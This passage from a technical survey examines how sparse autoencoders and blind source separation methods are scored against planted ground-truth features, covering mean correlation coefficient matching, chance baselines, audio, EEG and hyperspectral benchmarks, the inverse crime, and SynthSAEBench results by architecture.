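We now have a similarity for each latent-feature pair and need to combine these similarities into one score. Suppose there are two features and two latents. Latent a has cosines of 0.95 and 0.10 with features 1 and 2, and latent b has cosines of 0.90 and 0.20. Both latents match feature 1 and neither matches feature 2, but if we average each latent's highest cosine, we get (0.95 + 0.90)/2 = 0.925, which looks like a success.

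If each feature must be paired with a different latent, there are two possible pairings. Pairing feature 1 with latent a and feature 2 with latent b gives an average of (0.95 + 0.20)/2 = 0.575, and the other pairing gives 0.50. The score is the higher average, 0.575.

With n sources there are n! possible pairings, too many to try when n is large. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest average cosine in time that grows roughly with n³. Picking the highest cosine first, then the highest among the remaining sources, is simpler but less reliable. Suppose recovered source a has cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with known sources 1 and 2, and recovered source b has cosines of 0.90 and 0.50 with them. Matching a to 1 first leaves b with 2, for an average of 0.725, whereas matching a to 2 and b to 1 averages 0.90.

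The average under the best pairing is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka, who used it to compare true and estimated signals. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a version for dictionaries A and B:

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max_M Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

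The sum runs over the pairs (i, j) in a one-to-one pairing M, and n is the number of columns in the smaller dictionary.

An older score for SAEs, the mean maximum cosine similarity, appeared in a 2022 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. It takes the cosine similarity between each true feature and its most similar latent, then averages over the features. In the example this gives (0.95 + 0.20)/2, the same as one-to-one matching, so the missing feature still lowers the score. But one latent can be the best match for several features. If latent a is a blend with a cosine of 0.70 to both features, and b has a cosine of 0.10 to both, each feature's best match is a, so the score is 0.70.

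| Rule | Two latents on one feature | One latent blending two features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of each latent's best match | 0.925 | 0.40 |
| Average of each feature's best match | 0.575 | 0.70 |
| One-to-one matching | 0.575 | 0.40 |

When there are as many latents as features, the one-to-one score cannot exceed either of the other two scores, so it is high only when both of them are. This makes it roughly equivalent, for directions, to the Amari index, which checks both rows and columns.

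Researchers outside interpretability also differ on whether matches must be one-to-one. Vincent and colleagues suggest comparing a recovered voice with all the true ones and keeping the best result, which allows duplicates. Rapin, Bobin and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse and Non-negative BSS for Noisy Data*, pair recovered and true sources one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the best mean signal-to-distortion ratio. Even metrics called MCC don't always require one-to-one matching. In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026), MCC refers to an average in which each true parameter is matched to its best latent, and two parameters can share the same latent.

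Speech separation researchers use the best pairing in training as well as in testing. Suppose a neural network has to split a recording into two voices. Nothing in the recording indicates which speaker we listed first, so a correct separation in the other order would count as a large error. Permutation-invariant training computes the loss for both orders and updates the network with the smaller one. This requires knowing the true sources, so it isn't an option for an SAE trained on a language model.

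### How well random directions score

Random directions can reach an MCC of 0.4, so that score alone does not show partial success. To see why, suppose we fix a unit vector in d dimensions and draw another at random. If we choose the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one, the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to one, and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√d. For large d, it nearly follows a bell curve.

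With L random directions, we want the largest of L such cosines. A standard normal variable exceeds t with a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). We can expect about one of the L draws to exceed t when

L exp(−t²/2) = 1, so t = √(2 ln L)

Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

largest cosine ≈ √(2 ln L / d)

The approximation gives 0.40 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and 0.15 for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. These values are slightly high. The exact distribution, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give for absolute cosines, puts the averages at about 0.37 and 0.14. One-to-one matching lowers them a little further, because two latents can't be matched to the same feature.

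Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also give a shorter approximation that omits the factor of 2, and its values are too low. For their benchmark, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, it gives 0.11, while the version with the factor of 2 gives 0.16. They report about 0.15.

The cosine expected by chance depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of directions. A cosine of 0.4 would be weak evidence in a toy experiment with 100 dimensions, but in 768 dimensions it is far above chance. Spectra need a separate calculation because their entries can't be negative, so they all point in broadly similar directions. Two long spectra made of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

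### Unequal numbers of latents and features

Song and colleagues' formula for the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, so unpaired latents or features don't affect the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on their 16,384 features. Such an SAE could have an MCC of 1 with three quarters of the features missing.

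In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) copied some of ten true factors into an artificial representation and left out the rest. The MCC stayed at 1.0 even when nine of the ten were missing. Dividing by the number of true factors, rather than the number of matched ones, would have given 0.1. Both scores are valid, but the first measures only how accurate the recovered factors are, while the second also measures how many there are. A paper that reports an MCC should therefore state how many features were unmatched.

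Surplus latents cause the opposite problem. In Conjecture's toy data, SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as features still recovered nearly all the features, as measured by mean maximum cosine. But that score counts only the latents that best match each feature, so the extra ones could have been copies, blends or noise. Conjecture acknowledged that the score doesn't account for redundant copies. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) pairs factors and latents one-to-one, but it too averages only over the true factors when there are more latents than factors.

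Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a second number, uniqueness, to detect duplicates. They find the nearest feature for each latent, count the different features found, and divide by the number of latents. In the first example above, feature 1 is the nearest feature for both latents, so uniqueness is 0.5.

### One feature spread over several latents

One-to-one matching also assumes that a single latent should represent each feature. Suppose a dog feature has the same value whenever it is active, and an SAE represents it with two latents, one for small dogs and one for large dogs. Each latent has exactly the right direction, so both cosines are 1. But each is active on only half of the inputs that mention a dog, so its activation correlates with the feature at about 1/√2, or 0.71. If k latents share a rare feature equally, the correlation falls to about 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten latents.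 Adding the ten activations would still recover the feature perfectly.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar decline when they encoded each factor in several numbers, such as its sine and cosine. Their MCC, which uses correlations between activations, fell from about 0.85 with two numbers per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors were fully recoverable in both cases.

Some ICA researchers allow for this by treating a source as a group of components. *Towards Nonstationary, Nonparametric Independent Process Analysis with Unknown Source Component Dimensions* (2010) divides P into blocks, one for each pair of a true and a recovered group. It adds up the absolute values within each block and computes the Amari index from the totals. The index then penalizes leakage between groups but not blending within a group.

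To use this with an SAE, we would need to know which latents belong together. If we choose the groups after seeing the true features, a poor SAE can look good, because a large enough set of latents can approximate almost any direction. We would have to choose the groups beforehand, based on something else, such as the SAE's training data.

### Averages that hide two groups

An average can also combine a few excellent matches with many failures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and made some much more frequent than others. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and counted a feature as recovered if its nearest latent had a cosine above 0.8. Three kinds of SAE recovered 7–9% of the features, and the best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

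Suppose an SAE recovers 9% of the features exactly, and the other 91% have a cosine of 0.40 with their nearest latents, which is the chance level. The mean maximum cosine is then about 0.45. An SAE that recovered no features could have the same mean if its latents were all slightly closer to the features than chance. Plotting each feature's maximum cosine against its frequency, as Korznikov and colleagues did, distinguishes the two cases.

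The share of features matched above a cosine cut-off is a useful summary if the cut-off is high enough. Chance matches aren't a concern at a cut-off of 0.8, because in 100 dimensions a random direction has a cosine above 0.8 with a given feature less than once in 10²⁰ draws. Latents that blend two features are a more realistic concern. With 3,200 random features, a feature and its nearest neighbour typically have a cosine of about 0.37, so a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.83 with both. Nearest-latent scoring would then count both features as recovered. A cut-off of 0.9 or one-to-one matching would prevent this double counting.

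### Matching by direction or by activation

The original MCC compares signals, so for an SAE it would compare a latent's activations with a feature's values. Comparing directions takes less compute because it doesn't require any inputs, but we can do it only if we know the true directions. For real language models, we may instead know which texts have a certain property. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) therefore correlates activations with labels for known concepts, such as whether a text is about science or has a positive sentiment.

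The two kinds of matching can disagree when features occur together. Let s₁ and s₂ be two sources with equal variance and orthogonal directions, and suppose a method returns the blends

u = s₁ + 0.5s₂
v = 0.5s₁ + s₂

If the sources are uncorrelated, u has a correlation of 0.89 with s₁, and v has the same correlation with s₂. If the sources have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, both figures rise to 0.99, even though the blending is just as bad. The decoder directions for u and v have a cosine of 0.89 with the true directions in both cases. Joshi and colleagues prove more generally that an MCC based on activations approaches 1 for blended sources as the correlation between the true sources approaches 1.

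Activations also have a chance level. Joshi and colleagues estimate that for random activations it grows like √(2 ln L / n), where n is now the number of samples rather than the number of dimensions. In one of their tests, with half as many latents as samples, noise had an MCC of 0.83. They consider the score unreliable with fewer than about ten samples per latent.

Sparse features can require even more data than the formula suggests, because it assumes roughly bell-shaped errors. With 4,096 latents and 10,000 samples, the formula puts the largest chance correlation at only 0.04. But if a feature is active on only one of those samples, and each latent is also active on only one, chosen at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one latent is active on the same sample as the feature. That latent would correlate perfectly with the feature by chance. The reliability of a match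 for a rare feature therefore depends on how many samples the feature is active on.

Matching by direction avoids both problems, but a latent can have the right direction and still be active at the wrong times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when they made their features vary more in strength, every SAE's MCC improved while its ability to detect which features were active got worse. Strong activations make a direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to tell apart from interference. Rapin and colleagues give a related reason for scoring the sources instead of the mixing matrix, which is that in noisy data a slightly less accurate matrix can give cleaner sources.

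An evaluation can match latents to features by direction, then check the activations of each pair. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do roughly this, finding the nearest feature to each latent by cosine similarity and measuring how often the two are active on the same inputs. Several latents can share a nearest feature, so duplicates can all score well on this test, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's uniqueness score is needed to detect them.

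Each SAE latent also has separate encoder and decoder directions, and the pairing can change depending on which we use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches the latents of two SAEs once by encoder and once by decoder, then counts how often a latent gets the same partner both times. The same check would work with planted features if we matched latents to them once by comparing decoder directions with the true directions and once by comparing encoder activations with the true values.

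## Planted sources in audio, EEG, hyperspectral imaging and chemistry

Every matching score needs true sources, which rarely come with ordinary recordings. Researchers therefore make test data with planted sources. They can simulate everything, add real recordings together, or prepare a physical mixture and measure it. Each method is closer to real use than the one before, but researchers usually know less about the true sources.

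### Simulated brains and landscapes

SEREEGA is a Matlab toolbox that simulates EEG recordings. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* explains how it works. The user first chooses a model of the head. One of these, the New York head, distinguishes six kinds of tissue and gives how strongly a source at any of 75,000 locations would reach each of 228 sensors. The user then picks some locations and, for each one, the direction of the current and a signal. Multiplying the signals by the corresponding columns of the head model gives the scalp recording. This is x = As, and the user knows both A and s exactly.

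A planted source can be an area instead of a single point. *Comprehensive analysis of supervised learning methods for electrical source imaging* simulates recordings that each contain two patches of active cortex. Each patch grows outwards from a random starting location, and all the locations in it produce the same bell-shaped pulse. A method can get the centre of a patch right but its size wrong.

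The first of these papers also applies planted sources to interpretability, using SEREEGA to compare methods for explaining the decisions of neural networks trained on EEG data. The researchers knew which signals they had planted, so they could check whether an explanation identified them. However, they planted the signals in the network's input, not in its activations. A network can learn to rely on something other than the planted signal, and an accurate explanation would then look wrong.

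To simulate a hyperspectral image, researchers draw a map of each material's abundance, multiply the maps by known spectra and add noise. *Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Zhu, 2017) reviews a widely used synthetic image of this kind, whose settings users can adjust to test methods under different conditions.

Simulation lets researchers vary one difficulty at a time. Schobben, Torkkola and Smaragdis (1999), in *Evaluation of Blind Signal Separation Methods*, list about a dozen things that make sounds hard to separate, such as similar spectra, stretches of silence and nearly Gaussian sources. Their synthetic tests start with simple weighted sums, go on to delays and sparse echoes, and end with the dense echoes of a real room. They also warn that nobody can confidently simulate the complexity of real recordings, which includes subtle changes in a room's acoustics even when nothing seems to move.

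### Real recordings mixed on a computer

A more realistic option is to use real sources and simulate only the mixing. *Deep clustering* (2015) introduced the best-known speech dataset of this kind, now called WSJ0-2mix. Its sources come from a 1992 collection of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud. For each mixture, the researchers randomly picked two recorded sentences by different speakers and added them together, with loudness differing by up to 5 decibels, or about a factor of three in power. They made 30 hours of mixtures for training, 10 for tuning and 5 for testing. The 16 speakers in the test set don't appear in the training set.

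Because the researchers knew who was speaking in each mixture, they could see which mixtures their method struggled with. They measured the signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the power of the wanted voice with the power of the errors. For new speakers, the ratio improved by 5.8 decibels on average, but the improvement was 8.6 decibels for a man and a woman, 3.5 for two men and only 1.4 for two women.

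These mixtures still differ from most conversations because the speakers are reading aloud and never respond to each other, and the mixtures have no added echoes or background noise.

Mixing on a computer is less of a compromise for music, because engineers make most songs that way. MUSDB18 contains 150 full-length stereo tracks, about 10 hours in total, each with separate recordings, called stems, for vocals, drums, bass and everything else. *The 2018 Signal Separation Evaluation Campaign* (Stöter, Liutkus and Ito, 2018) splits it into 100 tracks for training and 50 for testing. The choice of sources is partly a convention. If a song has a guitar and a piano, both belong to "everything else", so a method gets no credit for telling them apart.

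### Recording one source at a time

Schobben and colleagues wanted real acoustics as well as a known answer. They placed all the speakers in a room, had them talk one at a time, and recorded each with every microphone. The silent speakers stayed in the room because their bodies affect the acoustics. The researchers then added each microphone's recordings together. Sound waves add in air, so the sum is what the microphone would have picked up if everyone had talked at once. They used two rooms, one with almost no echoes and an ordinary living room.

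This doesn't work for moving sources, since nobody can repeat a movement exactly. It also provides a reference only for the voice as it reached the microphone, echoes included, so a method that removes the echoes as well as the other voices gets a worse distortion score than one that leaves the echoes in. Schobben and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

EEG researchers can't use the same method, because they can't silence all but one of a brain's sources. The closest they can get is a phantom, an artificial head that conducts electricity and contains small current sources at known positions. Researchers can use phantoms to test real electrodes with real noise, but phantoms are electrically simpler than living heads.

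### Physical mixtures with known contents

DLR, the German Aerospace Center, built HySU, a similar test for hyperspectral imaging. Its researchers laid squares of bitumen, red metal, and red, blue and green fabric on a lawn, with sides from 0.25 to 3 metres, and photographed them from an aircraft. Cerra, Pato and Carmona (2026), in *Abundance Estimation Methods in Spectral Unmixing for Real Data*, used an image with 0.7-metre pixels, so one of the smallest squares would fill only 13% of a pixel.

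A square can straddle several pixels, and nobody knows exactly how much of it lies in each. Cerra and colleagues therefore compare areas instead:

estimated area = area of one pixel × sum of the abundances

Suppose a method assigns abundances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.05 to the four pixels around one of the smallest squares. They add up to 0.15, and each pixel covers 0.49 square metres, so the estimated area is 0.0735 square metres. The true area is 0.0625 square metres, so the error is 18%. Earlier tests with linear methods had similar errors, around 20%, for the smallest squares and around 2% for the largest. But an overestimate in one pixel can cancel out an underestimate in another, so an accurate area doesn't guarantee accurate abundances.

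Chemists can know the composition of a mixture by weighing its ingredients. In *A Multisensor Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset For Unmixing of Intimate Mixtures*, Koirala, Rasti and colleagues (2023) did this with five clay powders used in building materials. They prepared 325 mixtures of two to five clays, varying the proportions in steps of one seventh. Each mixture weighed 10 grams, and the scale was precise to 0.001 grams.

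Even so, establishing the answer took some work. Light reaches at most a few hundred micrometres into clay, so a camera records only the surface, whose composition might differ from that of the rest of the sample. Koirala and colleagues checked this with X-rays and found that the powders were well mixed. They also had to convert weights to volumes using each clay's density.

The linear mixing model made large errors when used to recover the proportions of the clays from the reflected light. Its estimates for many three-clay mixtures included only two of the clays. A more elaborate physical model, which accounts for light scattering among the grains, had the same problem. Data simulated from either model could not have revealed these errors.

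The weights also don't determine what counts as a source. The powder that Koirala and colleagues call calcium hydroxide turned out to be 48% calcium carbonate. A method that separated the two compounds would be chemically correct but would not match the reference, which treats the powder as one ingredient.

| Test data | Sources | Mixing | What researchers know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEREEGA | Simulated | Simulated with a head model | Every source and the mixing matrix |
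| WSJ0-2mix | Real speech | Addition on a computer | Each voice |
| One-at-a-time room recordings | Real speech and music | Real acoustics, then addition on a computer | Each source as it reached each microphone |
| HySU | Real materials | Physical | The material and area of each square |
| Clay powders | Real materials | Physical | The weight of each clay |

### The inverse crime

Simulated data can make a method look better than it is, usually because the same model is used to generate the data and to interpret them. Researchers who infer causes from measurements call this an inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) traces the term to a 1992 textbook by David Colton and Rainer Kress, who warned that the practice makes the problem trivial.

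For example, take a pixel that is half grass and half road, and suppose the camera has only two wavelengths. Grass reflects 10% of the light at the first and 50% at the second, and the road reflects 30% at both. Under the linear model, a pixel with a share a of grass has the spectrum

x = a(0.1, 0.5) + (1 − a)(0.3, 0.3)

which is (0.2, 0.4) for a = 0.5. A method that assumes this model recovers a share of exactly 50%.

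Now suppose some light hits both materials before it reaches the camera. A common way to model this is to add a term that multiplies the two spectra:

a(1 − a)(0.1 × 0.3, 0.5 × 0.3)

The pixel then has the spectrum (0.2075, 0.4375), and the linear method's best fit is 57.5% grass. A method that includes the extra term gets 50% for this spectrum but about 42% for the first one, where no light bounced.

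| How we made the data | Estimate of the linear method | Estimate of the method with bounces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without bounces | 50% | 42% |
| With bounces | 57.5% | 50% |

Each method is perfect on pixels simulated under its own assumptions and wrong on pixels simulated under the other's, so a researcher could make either one win by choosing the simulation. Neither result would show which method is better for real landscapes. Synthetic activations that are sparse sums of feature directions favour SAEs in the same way.

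The problem can also arise in data that are partly real. *A Tractable Two-Step Linear Mixing Model Solved with Second-Order Optimization* (2025) compares its own method with four others on part of the HySU scene. For this test, the researchers regenerated the image from the reference, adding variation in the spectra according to their own two-step model. This is a reasonable test of whether their algorithm can fit that model, but weak evidence that real spectra vary that way.

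Wirgin defends the inverse crime, which is testing a method on data generated from its own model, partly because it can reveal that a problem has several solutions. One of his examples is locating a mirror from the wave it reflects. Waves repeat, so mirrors at many distances produce the same reflection. Data from the method's own model are enough to expose this ambiguity, and a measurement at a second frequency can remove it. Data that meet all of an SAE's assumptions are useful too, because if the SAE can't recover the features from them, we know something is wrong without running a more realistic test.

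Wirgin's other argument is less convincing. He considers data that follow a₁p + a₂p², where p is the unknown quantity, and a method that assumes a₁p alone. The method's estimate is p + (a₂/a₁)p², so its relative error is |a₂p/a₁|. He concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not use a method unconnected to the model that generated the data. That is good advice for solving a problem, but someone testing a method wants to know how large this error is likely to be in practice. Data generated from the method's own model always make the error zero.

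Most researchers treat same-model data as a first check. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which is about imaging the inside of the body with electric currents, recommends it for finding bugs. The next test should use an independent simulation, or at least a much finer grid that doesn't line up with the method's own grid. *AdjointFlow* (2026) runs such a test on a method that reconstructs objects from scattered waves. The researchers trained the method on simulations from one numerical solver and tested it on data from less accurate solvers, which differed by up to 10%.

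This shows whether a method depends on the quirks of one solver. It can't show what happens when the physics is wrong, because all the solvers approximate the same equations. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) argues that, besides using a different grid, the test data should have different noise, some of it non-Gaussian, and the asteroid's surface should scatter light in ways the method doesn't model. Otherwise the method will seem to resolve more detail than it can.

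### References that are themselves estimates

Testing on real images would avoid the inverse crime if someone had measured what was in each pixel. Most papers on hyperspectral unmixing test their methods on a few standard images, such as Samson, Jasper Ridge, Urban and Cuprite, and compare the results with reference data called the ground truth, most of which nobody measured on the ground.

Zhu published references for all four images. He says he first decided which materials each image contains, using earlier papers and his own understanding of the scene. For Samson and Jasper Ridge, he then picked pixels that looked pure and used their spectra as endmembers. He took the endmembers for Cuprite, a mining area in Nevada, from a library of mineral spectra.

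The abundances were harder to determine because, as Zhu points out, people can't tell by eye whether a pixel is 30% or 40% trees. So he calculated them with an unmixing algorithm. The simplest version finds the abundances that best fit the pixel under the linear model, with the constraints that none is negative and they add up to one. He then compared the maps with pictures in earlier papers and with his understanding of the scene, and adjusted the settings until he was satisfied.

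These references may be close to the truth, but they favour methods similar to the one that produced them. For the earlier pixel with bouncing light, Zhu's procedure would give a reference of 57.5% grass. A linear method with the same endmembers would match this exactly, while a method that correctly found 50% would be given an error of 7.5 percentage points.

*SCA-Net* (2021) reports a method whose abundances for Samson differ from the reference by only about 0.00001. That is ten times finer than the precision with which Koirala and colleagues could weigh 10 grams of clay, and no survey of soil, trees and water could be that accurate. The most likely explanation is that the method reproduced an earlier calculation, so such a close match is very little evidence about the landscape itself.

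Researchers also disagree about how many materials the images contain. Urban, a scene in Texas, has three references, with four, five and six endmembers. The version with six splits "road" into asphalt and soil, and "roof" into two types. For Cuprite, *Effective Spectral Unmixing via Robust Representation and Learning-based Sparsity* (2014) cites papers that assume 10, 12 and 14 endmembers. *Spectral Unmixing via Data-guided Sparsity* (2014) uses 12, merging variants of the same mineral. A method that kept the variants apart would seem to have found too many materials. Zhu says that what counts as a pure material is subjective and depends on the problem.

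Cerra and colleagues write that real images with true abundance maps are "essentially non-existent". They describe Zhu's references as the output of other algorithms, not physical measurements. Some researchers therefore refuse to score results against them. *AE-RED* (2023) gives no accuracy scores for the endmembers or abundances of Samson and Jasper Ridge, on the grounds that no ground truth exists. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Based on Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) scores the spectra but evaluates the abundance maps only visually. Yet *Polyhedral Unmixing* (2026) presents the maps for Samson, Jasper Ridge and Urban as ground truth.

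Audio references have a milder version of this problem, because "clean" recordings can contain noise. Suppose a recording of a voice includes hiss with a thousandth of the voice's power. A method that returned the voice without the hiss would score only 30 decibels against this reference, and one that kept the hiss could score higher. If the mixture also contains a second voice with its own hiss, the method would have to keep one hiss and remove the other to match the reference, which may be impossible if they sound alike. This matters little when methods are improving by 6 decibels, but it makes differences between very high scores hard to interpret.

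### How to design the tests

Schobben and colleagues proposed using synthetic and real recordings together, and later experience supports this. Araki and colleagues report that scores on many simulated speech benchmarks are already so high that they have stopped improving, while neural networks have had only limited success with recordings of real conversations. The networks may generalise poorly because the simulated data they are trained on usually differ from real recordings.

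Intermediate tests help show where a method starts to fail. *LibriMix* (2020) describes WHAM!, an extension of WSJ0-2mix that adds background noise to the same kind of mixtures. If a method does well on WSJ0-2mix and badly on WHAM!, the noise is probably the cause. Shi, Tjandra and colleagues (2025) note in *SAM Audio* that clean stems, which would serve as references, are scarce or non-existent for real recordings. They still built a benchmark of real recordings, and trained a model to predict how people would rate the results.

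Tests should also deliberately break the assumptions of the methods they evaluate. Most EEG simulators plant connections between brain areas that follow a simple fixed pattern, so Anzolin, Toppi and colleagues (2021) built *SEED-G*, which can also produce connections that change over time or depart from the ideal model. Physical tests can break assumptions too. Koirala and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory dataset with three scenes. One is a flat checkerboard, where the linear model should hold. Another adds an upright board, so that light bounces between the two, and the third is mixed sand.

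Cerra and colleagues tested what happens when the list of possible materials is too long. They gave the methods the six correct spectra for HySU along with 12 irrelevant ones, such as trees and asphalt. A standard method with both of the usual constraints misjudged the area of the largest squares by 4% on average and the smallest by 59%. When they limited it to the six spectra that together fitted the image best, the error for the smallest squares fell to 37%. An SAE with far more latents than it needs might have similar trouble with weak features, but we can't tell that from this experiment.

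A fair comparison requires everyone to use the same data. Schobben and colleagues complained in 1999 that each paper seemed to measure something different on a different dataset. The Signal Separation Evaluation Campaign (SiSEC), which ran from 2007 to 2018, gave audio researchers common recordings, scores and software. For its last edition, Stöter and colleagues released the MUSDB18 dataset and compared 30 systems on its test tracks.

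The best systems had trained on additional music. When separating the accompaniment from the vocals, they did not differ significantly from oracle masks, which are filters calculated from the true stems. But systems with very different designs performed about equally well, and the organisers couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap came from design and how much from training data, though they reported which systems had used extra data. A shared test set can show which system is better, but finding out why also requires controlling the training data.

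SiSEC also made its data public, including the true stems for the 50 test tracks, so developers can tune their systems to those tracks, even unintentionally. The Music Demixing Challenge, which took over SiSEC's music task in 2021, used a test set that entrants couldn't access. If the test data is simulated and the program that generates it is public, developers can make as much practice data as they like, so the organisers may have to keep some of the program's settings secret as well as the test examples.

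## Planted features in neural network research

Interpretability researchers can plant features in much the same way. They choose a set of directions, decide when each one is active, and add the active ones together to make artificial activation vectors. Many such experiments have used fewer than ten independent features, which is too easy a test to tell us much about SAEs with thousands of latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench as a larger, shared alternative. A single GPU can generate about 300,000 of its activation vectors per second and train an SAE on them in 15 to 20 minutes.

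### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their directions are random unit vectors, which a short optimisation pushes slightly further apart.

To decide which features are active on an input, the program draws a number gᵢ for each feature from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one, and compares it with a threshold:

zᵢ = 1 if gᵢ > τᵢ, otherwise 0

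The threshold sets how often the feature is active, and is 2.33 for a feature that should be active on 1% of inputs. The features aren't independent, because each gᵢ is partly a weighted sum of 25 random numbers that all the features share. With the benchmark's settings, the correlation between the gᵢ values of two features is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. At a correlation of +0.05, two features that are each active on 1% of inputs are active together about 1.4 times as often as they would be if they were independent.

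A hierarchy adds much stronger dependencies. A golden retriever is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal, so a network should never represent "golden retriever" without also representing "dog" and "animal". The benchmark has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root. Every feature above the bottom level has four children, so each tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. The trees contain 10,880 features in total, and the other 5,504 features belong to no tree. A child can be active only if its parent is, and its strength rises and falls with its parent's. Only one sibling can be active at a time, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. If several siblings pass their thresholds, the program keeps one at random.

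These rules would make child features active less often than intended, so the program raises the rate at which they pass their own thresholds. If a parent is active on 10% of inputs and its child should be active on 2%, the child has to pass its threshold 20% of the time. A second correction accounts for cases where a sibling is selected instead.

The intended frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few features are common and most are rare. The frequency of the feature ranked i falls roughly as 1/√i, from 40% down to 0.05%. Finally, each active feature gets a value cᵢ, which averages 5 for the most frequent features and 4 for the rarest, and the program adds everything up:

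x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and b is a fixed offset. On average, 34 features are active at once. The vectors are about as long as those in one layer of the language model Pythia-160M.

### Results by architecture

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with the 4,096 latents they recommend.

Besides explained variance and MCC, they report an F1 score, which measures whether a latent is active on the right inputs. They match each latent to the feature with the most similar direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is really active, and recall is the share of the feature's activations that the latent catches. F1 combines them:

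F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows averages over five training runs with 25 active latents per input. The last column shows the F1 score with 20 active latents instead of 25.

| SAE | Explained variance | MCC | F1 | F1 with 20 active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.444 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.824 |
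| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.818 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.860 |
| ReLU | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.578 |

If we leave out the ReLU SAE, the higher an SAE's explained variance, the lower its MCC. Someone who chose among the remaining SAEs by reconstruction alone would pick the one that recovered the features worst.

The number of active latents matters as much as the architecture. Reducing it from 25 to 20 raises BatchTopK's F1 by almost 0.09 and shrinks Matryoshka's lead over it from 0.15 to 0.04. More active latents improve recall but lower precision, so a comparison at a single setting can exaggerate the difference between architectures.

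Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers, on the activations to detect each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. The comparison is uneven because the probes learned from the true labels and the SAEs didn't, but the probes' score shows that the activations contain enough information to detect these features.

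The gap has since closed. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how one of the benchmark's developers left the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem overnight. By morning it had raised F1 to 0.95, and within another day, with occasional suggestions, to 0.97. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Among other changes, Claude adapted an encoder from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that refines its first estimate over a few steps. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, which switches off any latent whose removal would barely worsen the reconstruction. This is higher than the probes' score, which is possible because a linear probe can't subtract the interference from other active features.

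These gains may not carry over to language models. The developer suspects that Claude partly tuned its SAE to this one synthetic dataset, and the new encoder seemed to break on a real model at the setting that worked best on the synthetic data.

### Why better reconstruction can mean worse recovery

About 25 of the 34 features active on a typical input are among the 4,096 most frequent. Active features contribute similar amounts of variance, so an SAE that recovered exactly those 4,096 features and their values would explain roughly three quarters of the total. The Matching Pursuit SAE explains 0.835 of it, so its latents or their activations must differ from the true ones.

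A simple way to gain variance is to blend a feature with its children. Suppose "animal" always appears with one of four kinds of animal, each equally often, and all five directions are orthogonal and have the same strength. The SAE has a latent for "animal" but none to spare for the kinds. If that latent has exactly the right direction, the missing child leaves a squared error of 1. If the latent instead has the direction

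animal + ¼(dog + bird + fish + horse)

the squared error falls to 0.75. The cosine between this blend and the true direction is only 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Training on reconstruction error favours the blend, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call hedging.

This limits the scores that any SAE of this width is likely to reach. The developer who ran the Claude experiment also trained a 4,096-column decoder on the true feature values, as if a perfect encoder had supplied them, and its MCC was only about 0.87. The best MCC in the table, 0.793, therefore looks closer to the attainable limit than it would if that limit were 1. Getting past 0.87 would probably take a different training objective.

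Matching Pursuit also explains more variance by adding false detections. After it has subtracted the latents that apply, some other latent will still overlap with the remainder by chance, and subtracting that latent improves the reconstruction. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best chance match has a cosine of about 0.14, so subtracting it removes 0.14², or about 2%, of the remaining squared error. In 256 dimensions, the figure is about 6%.

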